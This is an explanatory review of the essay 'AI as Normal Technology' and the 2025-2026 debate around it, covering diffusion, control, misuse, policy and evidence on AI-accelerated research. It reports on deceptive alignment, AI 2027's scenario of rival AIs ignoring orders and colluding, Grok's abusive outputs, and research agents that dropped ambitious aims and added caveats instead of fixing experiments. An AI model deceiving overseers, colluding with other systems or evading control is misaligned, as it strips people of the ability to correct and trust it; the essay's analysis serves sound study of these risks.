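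For work that is not high-stakes, the essay relies on an August 2024 survey. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found that 39.4 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, but estimated that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. They assumed that AI makes the work it assists 25 percent more productive, the median result of five experiments. This implies that overall labour productivity rises by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. They advised caution about the result, and CFO Dive reported that they called the estimate of hours "highly speculative".

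The economists thought adoption had been fast, as their title suggests. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent of people after three years, and the internet 20 percent after two. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive, and that counting users ignores how much they use the technology. By some measures, they say, generative AI may have spread more slowly than the PC. The objection is fair, but they give no figure for hours spent on early PCs, so their claim about slower adoption is a conjecture. The survey figures are also old. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of work hours assisted by generative AI had risen to 6.3 percent by about the second quarter of 2026. That series starts at 4.1 percent, which is above the top of the original range.

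"AI as Normal Technology" uses electrification as its historical evidence for a delay of decades. It cites the economic historian Paul David on how electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, similarly found that productivity in American manufacturing accelerated only after the First World War, as this new kind of factory spread.

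The history is sound, but applying it to AI assumes that AI will follow the usual pattern of diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor say openly that they expect this unless specific evidence shows otherwise. One difference that could matter a great deal is that an AI system, unlike an electric motor, might help people redesign the factory around it.

### Intelligence, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence is not one measurable quantity and that the important thing is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They are replying to the usual case for superintelligence, in which animals, humans and AI sit on a single scale of intelligence, with no obvious reason for AI to stop near the human level. Modern people have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and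 Kapoor consider AI another such tool. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and say there is no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent.

Part of this is true by definition, since people who have an AI system can always do what it recommends, but that doesn't guarantee that they contribute anything. "AI as Normal Technology" admits that in chess the human member of a team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that few real tasks resemble chess. The essay argues that human limitations are rarely so severe, and that in many areas people already perform close to the best anyone could, because chance makes the rest of the outcome unpredictable.

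They offer two predictions to test this:

- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams and have simple automated tools.
- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

These claims are more specific than most about superintelligence, but a fair test would have to settle several details. "AI as Normal Technology" sets no date and does not say how big a lead would be "meaningful". It also does not say how to treat minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasters, who may be right less often than their stated confidence implies. Persuasion will be especially hard to test. The essay criticises an earlier study of language models in which the largest sacrifice asked of some participants was to give a £20 bonus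 to charity, something people often do willingly. A better experiment would have to ask people to do something that really harmed them, which an ethics board would be unlikely to allow.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of control follows from the same reasoning. They describe a causal chain in which growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of control. People worried about superintelligence tend to think nobody can stop a highly capable system from gaining power, so they work on alignment, which means making the system's behaviour match what people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier in the chain, by limiting the power that capable systems get.

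They think engineers already know many ways to do this. An organisation can give a system access only to the data and tools it needs for its job, which security engineers call least privilege. It can also make the system's actions reversible, audit the system before use, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. They do not want a person to approve every action, because approval would either become a formality or make the system too slow to compete. The approver level in Feng and colleagues' scheme for agents has the same weakness.

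Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines. In the World Bank slides, Narayanan adds the example of radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would surpass them within five years. Projections still show the profession growing for decades, though apparently not because radiologists have any known skill at which they beat AI. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

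"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that market forces will drive most of this shift to oversight, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. That should hold where the errors harm the company itself, but where they harm others, the shift needs regulation. The essay's own discussion of social media shows how long regulation can take.

### Accidents, misuse and misalignment

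Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can lead companies to neglect safety, as it did in mining, meatpacking and aviation, but say that regulation has repeatedly fixed the problem. Their main modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit took more risks and failed. Four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample, though Cruise did lose its licence over safety. Harms from social media are hard to trace to a particular product, and they concede that neither markets nor regulators did enough about them. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

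"AI as Normal Technology" argues that there is less reason for a safety race between countries, because a country that deploys unsafe AI mostly harms itself. It compares AI with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. The comparison works only because the essay excludes military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate analysis. This is a large omission, because armed forces may well accept a less reliable system for fear that an enemy will deploy one first, and the harm from its errors may fall mainly on people in another country.

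The essay's central example of misuse is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or other information. An attacker might use AI to search social media for personal details, choose employees of a large company as targets and write each a convincing email. Each step could also be part of a legitimate marketing campaign. The model that writes the email doesn't have the information to distinguish the two, because only the attacker's own software shows how the steps fit together. Training the model to refuse such requests would block honest users or fail to stop the attacker.

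Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most of the protection to be downstream of the model, where an attack would do its damage. For phishing, this means email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training. For biological weapons, it means screening purchases of dangerous materials. AI can also strengthen these defences, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. The argument about context is persuasive for phishing, where filters have had decades to mature and a message that gets through usually does limited damage. It is weaker for biological weapons, where a single failure could be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor assert that defences against existing bioterrorism will also work when terrorists have AI, but offer little evidence for this.

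Misalignment differs from misuse in that nobody intends the harm. In a well-known thought experiment, someone tells a very powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it seizes the world's resources to do so. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that no organisation would give such a system that much responsibility. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, it would be sent back to its developers long before anyone let it run a factory.

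This works for a system that misunderstands its instructions, but not for one that behaves well during testing and badly once it has power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that leading models had already shown some deceptive behaviour by 2025. It calls deception an engineering problem and expects developers to have the advantage, because they can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. Much of the paper's confidence about misalignment therefore depends on detection keeping up with deception, which no one had firmly established by April 2025.

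"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could tell us whether it is, not that the risk is unlikely. For example, in early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and the 2 percent reflected what the astronomers did not yet know. More measurements settled the matter. An estimated 10 percent chance of nuclear war within a decade is different, because it depends mostly on events that have not happened yet.

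By this definition, a speculative risk can still deserve urgent attention, as the asteroid 2024 YR4 did. The comparison is generous to AI research, because astronomers knew exactly what to measure. "AI as Normal Technology" suggests studying whether the assumptions behind the paperclip story hold for real AI systems, but it does not describe a result that would show that the risk is zero.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, governments should worry more about harms such as inequality, mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and the decline of the free press. These harms come from people and organisations using AI to pursue their own interests. The paper considers them extremely serious, though unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

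### Policy when experts disagree

One common way to make decisions under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a policy costs 5 units and would prevent a catastrophe costing 1,000. If the catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening, the policy is worth 100 units, far more than it costs, but if the chance is 0.1 percent, the policy is worth only 1 unit, which is less than it costs.

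Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method for AI catastrophe because nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability. Car insurers can count past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. The other numbers in the calculation are just as uncertain, because a policy meant to reduce the risk might increase it. This is a strong objection to treating such estimates as measurements. But a government that refuses to state a probability still makes an implicit judgement about the risk when it decides how much to spend on prevention.

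"AI as Normal Technology" also argues from political philosophy that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop an AI model limits freedom in this way, whereas publicly funding defences does not. The paper attributes much of the opposition to California's AI safety bill in 2024 to this principle, and some of that opposition came from scholars with no money at stake. The principle is a moral commitment that no evidence about AI could establish. It also needs a limit, since reasonable people dispute the forecasts behind many ordinary safety laws.

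The authors' alternative is resilience, which for them means preparing before a shock so as to limit the damage afterwards, wherever the harm comes from. They sort the measures into four groups:

- **General social strength:** protecting the foundations of democracy, including a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Knowledge and capacity:** research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government and international cooperation.
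- **Direct protections:** early warning systems, defences against known risks, reporting of harmful incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers. The last of these continues the authors' earlier work on a safe harbor.
- **Spreading AI and control over it:** competition, the release of open models, wide access to AI for defence, and several regulators instead of one.

They think the first three groups would help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth would help if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously for now and being ready to change course. That advice is hard to reconcile with their own principle that policies should do no harm if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Changing course would also be hard with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download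 and run, because a government can't recall them once people have copies.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build models and bans on open-weight models. They argue that governments could not enforce such limits for long. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, well-funded organisations can afford the training, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch more and more computers. Falling costs suggest that any given capability will eventually spread, but a delay could still be useful, especially if defenders used the time to prepare.

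"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If many products depend on one company's model, a flaw in it exposes them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows. A society that relied on keeping models scarce would be badly prepared if one were stolen. Scarcity would also leave safety research to the few companies whose staff had full access. These are real drawbacks, but the essay does not weigh them against the danger of giving more people access to the most capable systems. That comparison depends largely on whether superintelligence is possible.

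The remaining proposals aim to help AI spread usefully. In 2000 an American law made electronic signatures valid, which helped people trust online commerce. "AI as Normal Technology" proposes similar rules where legal uncertainty holds AI back. It also favours worker training, open government data and a stronger safety net for people who lose work. For journalism, it suggests making AI companies negotiate with publishers under a regulator's supervision, and taxing those companies to help fund the press.

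## Responses to "AI as Normal Technology" and how its claims have fared, 2025 to 2026

"AI as Normal Technology" appeared about two weeks after AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which AI automates AI research and soon reaches superintelligence. The early adopters who matter most in the scenario are the AI companies themselves, politicians and their staff, and the armed forces. In its worst ending, the United States and China each rely on an AI to defend against the other country's AI, and the two systems ignore their orders and make a deal with each other. The timing was a coincidence, but many readers came to treat the two works as representing opposite ends of the debate.

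### The critique from the AI 2027 team

The AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario, published its objections that summer in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks this would remove most of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Several of its objections don't depend on that forecast.

One disagreement is about who sets the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor took much of their evidence from courts, insurers and hospitals, where an institution has to approve a new system. The AI Futures Project replies that these are the most cautious adopters and that the boldest will matter more. A doctor can use a chatbot without asking the hospital. The project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to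 79 percent in a year, and a survey in which 62 percent of programmers already used AI to help write code. It gives xAI as an example of a reckless company. In July 2025, an update led xAI's chatbot, Grok, to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. xAI briefly withdrew Grok and then restored it, and people kept asking it factual questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They say diffusion depends on how much people use a tool and for what, not on access alone. Almost a year after ChatGPT introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors reported using AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis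 in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

The two medical surveys almost certainly used different questions. The AI Futures Project is right that individuals can bypass their institutions, and the Grok episode counts against the essay's expectation that markets will punish poorly controlled AI. But a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still chooses the treatment. The critics make a stronger point about measurement when they note that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, so a small share of hours does not prove a small effect.

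In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they had dismissed the feeling that AI was arriving like a tsunami as a cognitive bias, but now think it has a real cause. In the 1990s, people waited years for computers and internet access to become affordable, and learned to use them in the meantime. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they mostly decide not to.

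The critics also dispute the claim that learning in the real world must be slow. Self-driving cars needed two decades, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months. The AI Futures Project concludes that the cars learned too little from each example, and sees no reason why AI should stay less data-efficient than people, or stop at their level. This weakens the claim that such learning must take decades, but it doesn't account for all of the delay. A teenager already has some sixteen years of experience of the physical world before the first lesson. And a regulator who wants to know how often a car causes a rare kind of crash needs records of a great many miles, however quickly the car learned.

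The most important objection is that the usual obstacles to diffusion hardly apply to AI companies, which face little regulation, are good at using AI and already work with their latest models. Capabilities could rise steeply before most hospitals or courts had changed anything, and the resulting systems might help remove the other obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted a gradual increase in automated research. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but points out that a gradual increase can still be dangerously steep.

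The guide replies that limits outside an AI system remain even if the system improves itself. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. This is a good answer where the obstacle is a law or an organisation, but a weaker one for the work of building AI, much of which happens inside AI companies. The guide concedes in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

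That footnote matters because the rest of the guide treats most news about AI as irrelevant to the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a disappointing model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view and that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical, since they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. But they accept that one kind of technical news, evidence that AI is automating AI research, would count against them.

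On safety, the AI Futures Project accepts that control without alignment is useful while AI is close to human level, but compares controlling more capable systems to espionage. An email provider knows that its spam filter isn't plotting against it, but an intelligence agency can't assume this about its own staff, so it needs loyal people as well as secure computers. Using AI for defence does not help if the defender's AI is misaligned too. The guide repeats the claim that control without alignment is possible, does not seem particularly hard and requires no scientific breakthrough, but it does not answer the comparison. It also says that the economic and safety arguments have largely separate foundations, so a reader can accept one and reject the other.

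The critics also object to the category of "speculative" risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had contrasted AI catastrophe with nuclear war, but forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. The middle half of estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 between 16 and 40 percent, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. The AI Futures Project concludes that the two risks differ only in degree, and notes that some people in early 2020 thought a COVID pandemic was too speculative to prepare for. This criticism of the distinction is fair, but it weakens the case for resilience less, because resilience is a way to prepare for risks that nobody can estimate.

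### What the two sides agreed

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the critique point by point because they thought the two sides would only talk past each other. They announced a joint statement instead. On 12 November Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. The other signatories were Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen from the AI 2027 team, and Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft. Some of the signatories had spent two days at a workshop in July looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

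The statement depends on the term "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Its main forecasts are these:

- Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology and will spread fairly gradually.
- If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the results will not be normal, and the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.
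- AI may beat human experts on all the main existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- Even at the end of 2029, AI may not be able to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Early that year people will still do most jobs, and AI will not be able to discover new science independently.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI, two to four years later than their estimates when they published AI 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would need a long feedback loop with the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

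Both sides also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. They would not let current systems control critical infrastructure or government decisions. They supported independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and safe harbors for researchers, which the institute has long advocated. Their disagreement about control is therefore mostly over whether it would still work on systems far more capable than people.

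The agreement makes the theories harder to test, because Narayanan and Kapoor predicted slow diffusion in 2026 and the AI 2027 team expected it too.

### Thompson's objection and the case against "extraordinary" measures

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted half of the argument, an option given in the guide. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, called the essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing on AI. In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, economic growth in the United States was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. Generative AI still assists only a small share of work hours. These figures support the essay's account of the economy, but they are not enough to decide between it and AI 2027.

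Thompson was much more worried about safety. In their reply, which the Knight Institute published later that month, Kapoor and Narayanan report that he pointed to cyberattacks and biological weapons. He argued that AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" regulation of what companies may release.

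Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow diffusion offers no protection here, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. They also say that Thompson never defined "extraordinary", and offer three marks of their own:

- The measure is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen.
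- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

A measure can be extraordinary without meeting all three criteria, but the more it meets, the stronger the justification it needs. By this standard, a ban on open-weight models would be far more serious than voluntary testing before a model's release, which is mild and could give defenders time to prepare.

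They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments could slow because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, they argue, and rivals match the best models within months, so controls would have to become steadily stricter to keep working. They also cite the American government's attempts in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and commerce. Their example on the other side is dynamite, which led to terrorism and then to greater surveillance powers, which Americans accepted.

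Kapoor and Narayanan take their main evidence for resilience from computer security. Freely available automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders gained from them because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from AI. The precedent is useful but incomplete, because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and AI agents may be able to carry out the others. It is also of little help with biology, where an outbreak can't be fixed with a software update. For biological threats, they again rely on controlling access to dangerous materials.

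In the reply, the authors openly acknowledge the main weakness of resilience, which is that it requires many agencies to pass laws, find money and work together. They think the US government is bad at this. Their comparison is therefore somewhat uneven, because they judge nonproliferation by how governments would really enforce it and resilience by how it would work if governments improved.

### A legal scholar's view, and a new organisation

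The law professor Paul Ohm reviewed the essay, the guide and the authors' book *AI Snake Oil* in Jotwell in June 2026. He thinks the word "normal" matters most because it places the burden of proof on people who say the coming years will be unlike anything before. He also likes the phrase because it covers a "very big tent", from scholars of racial bias to state legislators. Ohm belongs to this group, but he thinks the essay relies too much on resilience and says too little about how AI will strengthen a few already powerful companies and investors. This is a fair complaint about emphasis, because the essay does recommend competition but Ohm wants to treat concentrated power as the root cause of the danger.

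In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani announced a nonprofit called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to it. They say that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics see only the power, while people who want to protect existing professions and institutions see only the obstacles. STABL aims to consider both. For example, if clinical trials would delay a drug that AI helped discover, it would ask how to make trials faster without making them less reliable.

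Much of this restates the 2025 essay. The authors still argue that human and organisational change sets the pace and that resilience is the most neglected defence. But they are now more critical of the institutions that slow AI down, and they mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. Some people in Ohm's big tent may dislike this criticism.

They also now give more emphasis to recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they explained why they hardly discussed it. Now they say they take it seriously, and measuring progress towards it is the first item on STABL's research agenda. They have not accepted the usual forecasts, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones.

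### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Some of the best evidence for that gap comes from a study that Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for each question. The papers' original authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

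They gave overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, but tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They finished with more than half their budget unspent. A repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

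The study supports the essay's view that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do, but it is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Developers have also released stronger models since. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in tests of models from 2024 and 2025, in which agents beat human experts on AI research tasks with short deadlines but lost to them when the deadlines were longer.

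Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests otherwise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks studying the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their earlier pace. Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

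The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is progress at twice the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the measured speed-up several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. METR (2026), in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks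 the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A less dramatic explanation is that Anthropic's models may have begun improving faster in late 2025 because the training method behind reasoning models reached the company later than it reached OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that change. METR's view that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 is consistent with this explanation.

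The cause of the change in OpenAI's data is also unclear. In November 2026 the company published results for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. The results are given in log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

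In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that ordinary human research could explain most of this progress. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In early 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated ideas at once, and then used computing power it could not exploit before. The loss data therefore show rapid progress but cannot show that AI caused it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

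The METR assessment is therefore the stronger evidence. It counts against the guide's statement that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, although a twofold speed-up is far from a process that runs without people. According to the authors' footnote, it also makes their whole thesis somewhat more likely to be wrong, though it doesn't refute the claim that society will absorb AI slowly.

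The joint forecast that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029 has fared worse. In 2026 OpenAI's models disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. These results fit the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe, because a computer can check a mathematical proof. But they are hard to reconcile with the forecast unless "independently" means that AI must also choose the question.

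### Forecasting and persuasion

The essay's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events has held so far, but by a shrinking margin. The AI Futures Project had argued that people keep mistaking the best forecasting so far for the best possible. Pundits once seemed the best forecasters, then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" who beat them, and later teams and better software improved on individuals. The guide replies that human forecasting can improve with better data and tools, including AI, but that forecasting, unlike chess, does not give a decisive advantage to whoever can do the most computation.

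By 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute had found that language models were better at forecasting than the median member of the public but about 20 percent behind superforecasters. It projected that the models would catch up around the middle of 2027. Catching up would not refute the prediction in "AI as Normal Technology", which allows AI to match skilled teams, but a clear and lasting lead over teams with good tools would.

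The evidence on persuasion doesn't settle the essay's other prediction, which is about getting people to act against their own interests. In a controlled experiment published in 2025, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-on-one debates when it had personal information about the person it was arguing with. But people lose very little by changing their opinion in a debate. Lawsuits such as *Garcia* allege far more serious harm, but they include no comparison with what a human persuader could have done.
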